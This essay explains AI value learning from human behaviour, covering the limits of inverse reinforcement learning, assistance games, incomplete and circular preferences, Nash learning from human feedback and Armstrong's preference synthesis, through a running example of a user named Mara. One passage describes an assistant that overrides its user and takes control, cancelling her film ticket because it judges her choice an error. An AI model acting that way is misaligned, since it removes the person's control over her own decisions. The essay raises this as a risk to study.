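| Reasonable | Fairly well, but worse when tired | The class most of all | Get her to the class |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Follows π whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything |
| Greedy planner | Takes the action with the most immediate reward | To do exactly what π says | Copy her, mistakes included |
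| Anti-greedy planner | Takes the action with the least immediate reward | Not to do what π says | Avoid whatever she would do |
| Reversed | Gets the opposite of what she wants, except when she slips | To avoid the class | Keep her away from the class |

Choosing the wrong row can lead to large regret, which is how much lower the assistant's policy scores than the best policy under her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from the AI researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

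max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Here π is the assistant's policy. Negating a reward function shows where the half comes from. Suppose policies can score from 0 to 10 and the assistant's policy scores 7, for a regret of 3. If the true reward function is the negative of this one, scores run from −10 to 0 and the same policy scores −7, for a regret of 7. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one must be 5 or more. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't imply that such a loss is likely. But calling it unlikely requires an assumption about how people plan.

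Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, does not rule out the stranger pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program that produces any compatible pair can also produce π, with a short extra step that applies the planner to the reward function. A few lines of code then turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer than the pair it reverses.

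They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to include the exact size of this effect and the fact that it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Paul Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices in Allais's case were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

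### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that the argument would also discredit physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, but one could instead propose empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event. Yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well. According to the same reply, the conjecture also has a gap, because a reasonable pair may be complex without being more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest description of what a person does may include both. The degenerate pairs, which are built from that description, would then be slightly longer.

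This is a good reason to doubt the conjecture, but it doesn't deal with the reversed pair. A theory of physics with two minus signs that cancel is harmless because it makes the same predictions as the original. But an assistant takes the reward function out of the pair and pursues it with a better planner, so nothing cancels the minus sign in the reward function.

Another reply is that people tell us what they want, but their statements are evidence only if we assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. If Mara says she wishes she had gone to the class, that alone doesn't rule out the explanation that she wants nothing. Speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that ignores her wants could produce that sentence as easily as it produces a trip to the cinema. The assumption is sensible, but the participants who defended answers they had just rejected show that it sometimes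 fails.

Looking at the person's internal reasoning might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want to win his money. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he has an even better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would differ. If she wants to win, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, whereas if she wants to lose, she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad. To read this off a brain, someone would still have to establish which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

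Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what kinds of things people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. Evans and colleagues made another when they treated the pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias rather than as part of what the person values.

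For Mara, the assumption might concern tiredness. If tiredness distorts her choices, the assistant should encourage her to go to the class even when she is tired. If a tired person's wish for a film is as genuine as any other wish, the assistant should book the film. She behaves identically in both cases, so observing her further won't show which assumption is right. Asking her may not settle the question either, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values vary with details as trivial as question order.

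### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Mara may not have a utility function to find. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made this objection to behavioural economists who try to "purify" people's preferences by removing the effects of error. In their view, this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. It assumes that the inner agent's consistent preferences would appear if inattention, weak will and bad arithmetic were removed. They argue that psychology gives no reason to expect this.

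Suppose Mara knows everything relevant about the class, the work and the film, reasons perfectly and has complete self-control. She might still want a class when rested and a film when tired, or notice different features of an evening depending on what she compares it with. Her choices would then vary even though she had made no mistakes. If the assistant fits one utility function to those choices, it has to call some of them errors only because they don't fit.

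Defenders of the method can answer that a utility function need not exist in the brain to be useful, and that a rough set of utilities may be all the assistant needs to choose flights. That seems right when different reasonable error models would lead to the same booking. In Mara's case they lead to different bookings, so the objection matters in practice.

### Deferring to a person whose utility is unknown

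The AI researcher Stuart Russell and his colleagues responded to the risk of inferring the wrong utilities by having the AI remain uncertain about them. In an assistance game, a person and an AI system both aim to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. Her choices, instructions and objections are evidence about it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) explains that such a system defers to human correction instead of pursuing a fixed target.

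A small calculation shows why. Suppose the assistant is considering booking a weekend course for Mara, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Booking it without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, and Mara agrees only when the course is good for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking can never do worse than acting alone if she always answers correctly and the question costs nothing:

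E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The advantage disappears once the assistant is certain whether u is positive or negative, because her answer can't then change what it should do.

The value of asking also shrinks if Mara makes mistakes. If she gives the right answer with probability q, asking is worth 0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4. At q = 0.7 this is 3, still better than booking without asking, but below q = 0.6 the assistant does better not to ask. If the assistant learns more and becomes 90% sure that the course is good for her, this threshold rises to q = 0.9.

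How far the assistant defers therefore depends on its error model. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss earlier work showing that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would not always obey that person. Such a robot would take control away from the person, which they call the "darker side" of this argument. In their formalism, replacing an imperfect planner with a perfect one always raises the score. If the assistant concluded that Mara wants the class and that her film evenings are errors, it would gain by cancelling her film ticket. Mara objects to that, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

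Uncertainty also protects Mara only against the possibilities the assistant considers. *The Specification Trap* observes that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If the assistant assumes noisy rationality, Mara's 300 choices give each utility gap a standard error of about 0.16 points. Ten times as many choices in the same proportions would reduce it to about 0.05. The assistant would become more certain that the three evenings are equally good and see less reason to ask her.

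### When the error model is wrong

Designers can check a model's predictions against what people do, but they can't check its utilities this way, so a wrong error model may go unnoticed. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would bring it below 99%, and training for accuracy would then favour the wrong explanation.

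They also simulated someone who has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After she had waited six days, a model based on noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to her not caring enough about the task to do it. When she did it on the final day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

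Using the wrong model of human error can impair value learning more than the errors themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which some kinds of irrationality made rewards harder to infer and others made them easier to infer, provided the system knew which kind was present. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt inference far more than the differences between kinds did. In one example, a simulated person can see only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward. A system that assumes noisy rationality would infer that a larger reward farther away can't be worth much more to her, when in fact she hasn't seen it.

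Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which errors different models can tolerate. A system that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any deviation from that assumption. A system that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate some. It will still learn which policy is best for a person as long as she takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. It will rank all the other policies correctly as well only if her choices follow the noisy-rationality formula exactly, although it can be wrong about β. Mara's choices don't meet even the weaker condition. However one ranks her three evenings, she chose the worse option from at least one pair 70% of the time.

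The same analysis found that standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor, the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose a reward function gives Mara 990 points for entering a gym and takes away 1,000 when she leaves the next day. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the penalty is worth −990 when she enters, so the two cancel and can't be detected from her behaviour. If the true factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only −980, and each visit gains her 10 points. A system that assumed 0.99 might learn this reward function and later send her to the gym for no reason. Larger bonuses and penalties would make the error larger.

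That result concerned only whether the learned ranking was exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how wrong it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way. However small the error in the discount factor, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same holds for a slightly wrong model of how actions affect the world. Small differences between a person's actual behaviour and what the error model predicts can cause even larger errors.

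These are worst cases, and ordinary cases may be much better. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) likewise showed that small biases chosen to do harm can cause arbitrarily large errors. It also identified assumptions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the human model, and supported this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that many of these results depend on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold in typical situations. They agree that limiting the reward functions a system can learn might rule out the worst errors, provided that the system can still learn the true reward function. How accurate an error model has to be in practice is still an open question.

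*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that some mistakes are harmless. If a system is wrong about how noisy a person's choices are, this only scales the learned reward up or down, and if the person is slightly mistaken about her objective, the resulting error stays bounded. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider a problem that standard error models leave out, which is that records may omit something the person knew. A doctor's decision may look like a mistake only because the file omits what she saw at the bedside. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. Applied to Mara, it might suggest that the record lacks some fact about her evenings, such as how tired she was.

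A model of human error can also leave out limits on attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models simulated drivers who don't notice everything on the road. For comparison, it fits a standard model that assumes full attention and can add a bonus for driving over patches of ice. With that bonus, the standard model might reproduce an inattentive driver's route quite well, but a car built to maximize the bonus would steer towards the ice.

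People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that noisy rationality describes someone who fails to act on what she wants, and so leaves out someone who is still learning what she wants. It replaces fixed preferences with estimates of a true reward function, with her average error shrinking towards zero over time. This would suit Mara if she had only just started the class. But if her choices kept going in a circle for years, there would be no such reward function for her estimates to approach.

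*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps noisy rationality but lets β vary from one comparison to the next. Comparisons that a bias has probably distorted get a lower β and so influence the reward model less. If the assistant gave a low β to the evenings when Mara was tired, her choices of the film might have little effect. The cycle could then disappear and the class could rank first, but someone would still have to decide that tiredness is a bias.

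## Value learning without a single ranking of outcomes

All of these methods give Mara one utility function and treat the choices that don't fit it as mistakes. Value learning can assume less. The assistant could learn a ranking with gaps, remain unsure which of several rankings is right, or record how she chooses between each pair of options without forming a ranking. In each case, the preferences it has learned will leave some decisions unsettled.

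### Ranking only what her choices agree on

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, drop completeness very cautiously. Under their rule, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They need no model of her errors because they don't try to work out what she really wants. They use her choices as guidance where those choices agree and treat the rest as ambiguous.

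Mara chose each evening option over each of the others at least 30 times in 100. The rule therefore leaves all three unranked, and the assistant can book any of them. The rule does rank some of the job offers. If she never takes job A when she could have it with £1,000 more (A+), then A+ ranks above A. The same goes for job B. The assistant would always choose the extra £1,000, but it couldn't choose between the two employers because they stay unranked.

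Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a circle, so nobody can use them to drain a person's money. Suppose the class ranked above work, work above the film, and the film above the class. If Mara were offered all three, she would have to choose one, and it would rank below another available option, which the rule forbids. The proof relies on knowing what she chooses from all three, but her assistant has only ever offered pairs. If she had chosen the same way every time, the rule would rank the options in a circle based on that record. Offering her all three would break the circle. If she picked the class, for example, the film would no longer rank above it, because she would have chosen the class with the film available. The class would still rank above work, and work above the film. The ranking would not be transitive, because the class and the film would be unranked, but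 the class would be the only option with nothing ranked above it.

Among rules that never overrule a choice, this one ranks as many pairs as possible, but a single slip in a thousand choices can remove a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst leave out choices made under confusion or manipulation. The analyst must then again judge what counts as a mistake, and they want that judgement stated and justified. Tiredness may not require such a judgement. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person is choosing, and by the same logic a film when tired is a different option from a film when rested. If Mara's choices never vary on tired evenings, the rule can rank her options for those evenings.

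### Several utilities at once

A list of a person's comparisons between options doesn't help predict her preferences about a concert she has never been offered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this objection to storing preferences only as comparisons. They recommend compact representations that still allow some options to be unranked relative to each other, such as utilities with several components.

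Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how a system could learn these components. They simulate a person with two utility functions who sees a set of options and may keep more than one of them. Three of the options score as follows:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7.25 | 1.79 |
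| Q | 9.47 | 3.05 |
| R | 9.10 | 8.88 |

When she is offered P and Q, she keeps only Q, which is better on both utilities. When she is offered Q and R, she keeps both. The learner isn't given the scores, so it searches for pairs of utility functions that would produce the choices she made. It recovered both functions well from 100 choices among 60 options. However, the simulated person did have two utilities, and the learner was set up to look for two.

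R scores 0.37 lower than Q on one utility and 5.83 higher on the other, but this doesn't show that R is better overall. Her choices reveal only the order of the options on each utility, so the sizes of the two gaps can't be compared. Her preferences are no longer complete, but her strict preferences are still transitive, because if one option beats a second on both utilities and the second beats a third on both, the first also beats the third on both.

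For larger sets, the assistant needs a rule for which options to keep. It could keep every option that no rival beats on all utilities, or only those that score highest on at least one. With three options scoring (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the first rule keeps all three, while the second drops the compromise, (4, 4). Benavoli and colleagues use the second rule in their example, but it would be a poor choice for someone who likes compromises.

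Mara's job offers fit this model. Suppose one utility reflects her career and the other her life outside work, job A scores (6, 5), job B scores (4, 5.95), and each extra £1,000 adds 0.1 to both of a job's scores. A+ then scores (6.1, 5.1), which beats A but not B. Adding £1,000 to B instead wouldn't make it beat A. An extra £10,000 would bring job A to (7, 6), which beats B on both scores, so she would take it. The alternative explanation is that she has one utility function and can't perceive small differences. This predicts that she wouldn't notice the £1,000 between A and A+, but she does. That explanation would therefore also require differences to be harder to perceive between employers than within one job.

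### What forced choices do to the learner

Developers usually make people pick one answer. Benavoli and colleagues model how someone with two utilities chooses when she has to pick between incomparable options. They assume that she blends the utilities, giving weight w to the first and 1 − w to the second, and that w varies a little from one occasion to the next. Between Q and R, she would pick Q only when w exceeded 0.94. If w varied around that threshold, she would sometimes pick Q and sometimes R, but she would always pick Q over P.

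If x leads y by Δ₁ on the first utility and Δ₂ on the second, the chance that she picks x is roughly

P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (t × Δ₁ + (1 − t) × Δ₂) / (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

where t is her average weight, τ is how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A learner that assumes one utility function would read this as a person who makes random errors, and more of them when the options pull in different directions. She has made no errors. She has had to answer a question to which she had no answer.

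The misreading affects whether an assistant asks Mara. In the weekend course example, the surer the assistant was that the course would be good for her, the more accurate her answers had to be for it to defer to her. An assistant that is completely certain of her utilities and assumes she sometimes makes mistakes never defers. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each gave 30 noisy preferences. A learner that kept only its single best estimate of their utilities, as a standard neural network does, never deferred to any of them. Three learners that represented uncertainty about the utilities sometimes deferred.

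Forced choices therefore do the most harm when combined with certainty. The simulations tested random error with a single utility, so they confirm the effect of certainty but don't show how often incomparable options cause the problem in practice.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't choose, and learning several utilities from the answers. They prove that, if the person makes no errors, no other action then beats deferring on every utility. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single utility, where an uncertain assistant always does best by deferring to an error-free person. With several utilities, accepting job A without asking may also be unbeaten, because A and B are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues have the assistant take no action in such cases, an extra rule that doesn't follow from Mara's preferences.

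Forced choices could also explain her evenings, but only if she has at least three utilities. With two, any pair of options swaps order at most once as the weight moves from one utility to the other, so the option she picks more than half the time is also the one she prefers at her median weight. Her majority choices would then all follow the ranking at that weight and could not form a circle.

### Uncertainty about which ranking is right

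Another approach keeps the rankings complete and transitive but gives up certainty about which one to use. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that high-stakes AI systems should always remain somewhat uncertain about the ranking. He starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about the value of different populations.

Suppose some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Making everyone in the happy population a little happier and adding a great many people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't seem to make things worse. If enough people are added, replacing this population with an equally large one in which everyone has the same welfare, slightly above that of the added people, seems at least as good because it removes the inequality. Making everyone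 slightly happier after that is clearly better. The result is a huge population of lives barely worth living that is better than the happy one, which contradicts the assumption. Each of these judgments seems right, but no single ranking can include all of them.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a system that simply rejects one of these principles. Learning from people doesn't avoid the problem, because supervisors who hold all the principles will give contradictory judgements. He proposes that the system assign probabilities to several rankings, and he calculates how much uncertainty it needs. Any ranking breaks at least one link in a circle, so the probabilities of breaking each link add up to at least 1. In a circle of n links, at least one link must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. A system that leaves comparisons open instead of assigning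 probabilities has to leave at least two open, because transitivity would settle a single open comparison from the others.

The same mathematics applies to Mara. For a circle of three links, it again gives the triangle inequality, so the assistant cannot be more than two-thirds confident in all three links at once. This limit is slightly below her 70% frequencies.

The case for applying this argument to Mara is weaker. The theorems are troubling because people find each principle hard to give up even after careful thought. Mara's three majorities may be just habits, and she might readily call one of them a mistake, as Tversky's student did. Choosing the film 70 times in 100 also doesn't make it 70% likely that the film is better for her, unless she has a true ranking that her choices reflect imperfectly. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among other goals, such as freedom and knowledge,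 but competing goals don't by themselves make preferences circular. Mara hasn't decided how much of her career she would trade for life outside work, but she could do so without contradicting herself. The argument does apply to her directly if she asks the assistant to divide her donations between saving lives and improving them, because she would then be ranking populations herself.

How the assistant acts on its uncertainty also matters. If it gave each possible ranking a utility function on a common scale and maximised the average, it would again be using a single utility function to rank all outcomes. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as choosing the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. If the three rankings in Mara's circle are equally likely, each evening has a one in three chance of being best, so the assistant would ask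 every time.

### Keeping the circle

A learner can also drop transitivity and store the chance of each option beating each other one. Mara's record then needs no correction:

| | Against class | Against work | Against film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Work | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Film | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Every pair of options gets a number, so a form of completeness remains. An entry of 50% doesn't show whether she is indifferent between the options or can't compare them, but checking how the entry changes when one job comes with the £1,000 raise would.

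A language model has too many possible answers to list in a table. Some preference models therefore take two answers together as input and predict which one a person would choose, but comparing every pair among 20 answers takes 190 predictions. The General Preference Model instead represents each answer as a vector, a list of numbers that it computes once. A vector of two numbers can be pictured as an arrow on a circle. If the arrows have length 1, one answer's advantage over another is the sine of the angle between their arrows, measured in a fixed direction. The curve used in the Bradley–Terry formula turns this advantage into a probability. Three such arrows spaced 120 degrees apart each have an advantage of 0.87 over the next, which gives a 70.4% chance of winning and almost exactly matches Mara's record.

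*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in this model. Suppose Mara would drop any of her three evenings for dinner with her sister. To beat all three, the dinner's arrow would have to lie less than half a turn from each of them in the same direction, and no position on the circle allows that. Longer vectors help, but for any fixed length there is some circle of preferences to which no option that beats them all can be added. Huang and colleagues solve this by giving each answer an ordinary score as well as a vector. They use a theorem that splits any set of pairwise advantages into a ranking part and a circular part. Mara's three evenings would all get the same score, with the vectors accounting for her majorities, and the dinner would get a higher score.

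Adding this to a small language model, Gemma-2B-it, improved its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of how well models pick the better answer, by 1.23%. Huang and colleagues then used the preference model to train a language model, gradually adding the circular part after the ranking part. In comparisons scored by an AI judge, the trained model's answers won 44.75% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, well ahead of training with either part alone. These gains suggest that the combined model is useful, but they are weak evidence that individual people have circular preferences, since a more flexible model may predict pooled or noisy judgements better for other reasons.

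### Drawing lots for the evening

When preferences are circular, no option is best, so the system needs another goal. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the choice as a game between two policies. Each policy proposes an option, and its score is the chance that the person prefers its option to the other's. The method trains toward a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can improve its score by changing alone. Against any other policy, the person prefers the equilibrium policy's option at least half the time.

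For Mara, this policy draws each evening one time in three. A rival that always proposes the film wins half the time against it:

⅓ × 70% + ⅓ × 30% + ⅓ × 50% = 50%

The class and work do no better. Any other mixture would lose more than half of comparisons to some single option. For example, if the assistant booked the class 40% of the time and the film and work 30% each, always proposing the film would win 52% of comparisons.

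Finding the equilibrium can be difficult. Most algorithms for it include a penalty that keeps the system close to some starting behaviour, which biases the solution. If Mara's assistant had started out suggesting mostly films, it would keep suggesting too many. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that one algorithm without this penalty converges to the equilibrium of the original game whenever some equilibrium gives every option a nonzero probability, as Mara's does. The method in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) does not use a game, and instead repeatedly replaces the current answer with one that people tend to prefer to it. With Mara's preferences, it would tend to move from the class to the film, then to work, then back to the class, and never settle.

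Researchers designed Nash learning mainly for groups. In the version in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), each entry in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to another. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) adds more opponents to the game, arguing that a single opponent can't represent the variety of people's preferences. A lottery has some appeal when a group disagrees because, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out, a policy that always gives the same answer can't reflect a lack of consensus. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had to spend the evening together, drawing lots would give each of them an equal chance of their favourite. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, in a similar group of three, the Bradley–Terry formula would be valid for each person's preferences taken separately.

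The lottery's benefit to Mara is less clear. Suppose she prefers the class when rested, work before a deadline and the film when tired. Suppose also that these evenings are equally common and that her three rankings are the ones that form a circle. The lottery gives her the best option on a third of evenings and the worst on another third. Always booking the class does exactly as well. An assistant that checked whether she was tired or had a deadline could give her the best option every time.

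If her preferences run in a circle even on a single evening, she will usually prefer another option to whatever is booked, and the lottery at least doesn't favour one option arbitrarily. But its guarantee applies to the policy as a whole, not to each evening's booking. When the lottery draws the class, she would still choose the film instead 70% of the time. The lottery can also respond to her choices in unexpected ways. If she chose the class over work 72 times instead of 70, the equilibrium would book the class and work 32.3% of the time each and the film 35.5%. She would get fewer classes after liking the class slightly more, because work, the option she tends to choose over the film, now loses to the class more often. Using one utility function was worse with the same change, since it led to the class being booked every evening. Still, an assistant should be able to explain its bookings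 to the person it serves, and the lottery's would be hard to explain.

Like Bradley–Terry scores, the table shows how often she picks an option, not how much she cares. It also leaves out that she doesn't want to be made to attend the class.

### Choosing among what remains

In the job-offer example, three of these methods do not settle which employer Mara should work for, the choice that matters to her. Bernheim and Rangel's rule permits either A+ or B, and so does learning two utilities. Nash learning rules out A, because A+ always beats it, but any mixture of A+ and B is an equilibrium.

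The more utilities a learner considers, the more options remain. Suppose the assistant finds 20 flights whose scores on different utilities are unrelated. With one utility, a single flight is best. With two, there are on average about four flights that no other flight beats on both, and with five utilities there are about 14 that no other flight beats on all five. Keeping only flights that come top on at least one utility would leave at most five, but it would discard flights that do fairly well on several utilities without being best on any.

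Eckersley lists several things a system could do when its ranking gives no answer, and finds none of them ideal. It could do nothing, but then both job offers would lapse. It could ask the user, which is reasonable for a job but tiresome if she must choose between 14 flights for every trip. It could look harder for a clearly better option, and this seems the most useful of his suggestions for Mara. If the assistant persuaded the first employer to add £10,000 to its offer, that would settle her choice, and the assistant would not have to decide how she should weigh her career against the rest of her life.

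The system could also choose at random or treat the remaining options as equally good. If it treats them as equal, any small consideration can determine its choice, including one that has nothing to do with her, such as an airline's commission. Her ranking doesn't prevent this, because it permits every flight on the list. The choice of what to suggest can also serve someone else. Benavoli and colleagues describe a system that proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. They call this strategy "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges, and companies that charge by use profit from them.

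Asking Mara about the jobs may still be useful after she has said that she can't compare them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision as three steps, in which a person evaluates the options by separate standards, works out how to weigh those standards on this occasion, if she can, and then decides. On this account, a week's thought could lead Mara to a new trade-off, so her answer wouldn't reveal a ranking that the assistant had missed. The assistant should record that she took job A, when she took it and that she found the jobs incomparable beforehand. If it recorded only that she chose A over B, it would treat her next hard choice between career and home as one she had already made.

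## Building a utility function out of contradictory partial preferences

If Mara's ranking has gaps, someone has to settle every decision the ranking doesn't cover. Another approach is to combine her preferences into one utility function even though they conflict. Its designers construct this function using rules they have to defend, and they don't claim to have discovered it in her.

Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, published a plan of this kind in 2019. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about the plan, describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions and the rules for combining what it finds. He wants the result to be a utility function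 because he expects one to be more stable than other kinds of preference. An AI that could modify itself might gradually make inconsistent preferences consistent in a direction nobody chose, so he would rather choose the consistent version in advance.

### Comparisons in her own head

The raw material is partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her own mental model of the world. She imagines two situations that differ in one respect and keeps everything else the same, as when she thinks that she would rather be rich than poor. Armstrong defines them formally in *Partial preferences and models*. Split the description of a world into x, the part she is comparing, and y, the background. She has a partial preference for x₁ over x₂ if she judges that

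x₁ + y is better than x₂ + y, for every background y in her model,

where + joins the two parts into one complete description. When Mara compares the class with the film, the backgrounds she has in mind are probably ordinary weekday evenings. Her judgement doesn't cover an evening when her sister is in hospital.

To find these comparisons, the AI would have to know which activity in Mara's brain represents the class. Armstrong suggests checking whether the activity predicts facts about real classes. Until someone can do that, the practical method is to ask her. He allows only short questions about situations she can easily imagine, because a long conversation can create the preference it was supposed to uncover.

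This step contains two normative assumptions. The first is that mental comparisons count as preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that this is a choice, and someone else might instead count her habits or whatever makes her happy. The second comes from the limit on questions, which favours her quick answers over those she would give after a long discussion. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, he argues that designers will have to build such assumptions into an AI deliberately, because people apply them by instinct and find them hard to spell out.

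### From comparisons to numbers

Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it. Asking people for these weights is unreliable. A comment on *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong's worked example, points out that people struggle to use one scale consistently when some things matter vastly more to them than others, and may not notice the difficulty.

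Armstrong's first rule for combining equally strong preferences gave half a point to the better option in each comparison, took half a point from the worse one, and added up the results. He explains in *Toy model piece #5* why this fails. His example, with cities in place of letters, is someone who prefers Rome to Paris and Oslo, and Paris to Oslo, Bern and Cork. Rome wins two comparisons and scores 1. Paris wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1. The two cities tie even though this person prefers Rome to Paris, and Paris would score higher than Rome if they also preferred it to Bonn.

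His replacement chooses the utilities that minimise

Σ w × (w − (u(better) − u(worse)))²

where w is the weight of each comparison. On its own, a comparison of weight w would put its two options w points apart. When comparisons disagree, the formula finds a compromise. If every weight is 1, Rome ends up 2/3 of a point above Paris and 4/3 above Oslo.

The formula uses w both for how much better one option is and for how important it is to get their order right. Armstrong notes that the two could differ but thinks they usually go together in people. They don't always, since Mara might be quite certain that the class is slightly better than work.

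Partial preferences can also be circular. Armstrong's example in *Toy model piece #1* is someone who thinks Australia's coastal cities get nicer as you go clockwise. If Mara's three evening preferences have equal weights, the formula gives the class, work and the film the same utility, as noisy rationality did. Unequal weights break the tie, but sometimes produce an odd ranking. If her preference for the class over work had twice the weight of each of the others, the formula would rank the class first, the film second and work last. This ranking overrules two of her three preferences, although putting work second and the film last would overrule only one.

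The job offers show a more serious problem. Mara prefers A+ to A, and she prefers job B with the same raise, B+, to B, but no comparison connects the two employers. In such cases, Armstrong sets the average utility of each unconnected group to the same value. With weights of 1, A+ and B+ both get ½, and A and B both get −½. This treats Mara as indifferent between A and B, which she finds incomparable. The assistant would therefore choose A+ over B, although she has said that £1,000 doesn't settle the matter.

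The averages also depend on which questions the assistant asked. Suppose it had also asked about a further £1,000 from the first employer, and she preferred that to A+. The utilities in the first group would become −1, 0 and 1. A+ would fall from ½ to 0, and the assistant would now choose B+ over A+ because of a hypothetical raise.

### Preferences about preferences

Meta-preferences then change the weights. In the worked example, a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, but sloppy training has also given it preferences about where objects sit on a conveyor belt. The robot has a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This is stronger than two preferences that don't involve bins, so it removes both. Another meta-preference, for treating eggs and cubes alike, narrows the difference between their weights but is too weak to make them equal.

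This could help with Mara's evenings. Suppose she wishes that tiredness influenced her less, and this wish halves the weight of her preference for the film over the class. With the other two weights still at 1, the formula puts the class 0.375 points above work, and work 0.375 points above the film. The plan's main advantage is that Mara decides that tiredness is a bias, whereas with an error model the designer had to decide this.

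The designers still assume that a wish to be different should reduce the weight of what she wants now. They must also limit which preferences a meta-preference can affect. For example, a meta-preference that all simple meta-preferences should count for less is itself simple, so it would reduce its own weight. Armstrong avoids most of these loops by arranging meta-preferences in levels and letting each one affect only those at lower levels, but he has no complete solution for preferences that refer to themselves.

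Mara's wish not to be made to attend the class shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose she has a ticket for tonight's film. If the assistant cancels it, she will certainly go to the class. If it leaves the ticket alone, there is a 30% chance she will go, based on her record. At first, attending has a weight of 4 and not being made to attend has a weight of 2. Then the assistant learns of her meta-preference for making her own decisions about her time, which adds 3 to the second weight.

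| Weights for attending and for not being made to | Cancel the ticket | Leave the ticket alone | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
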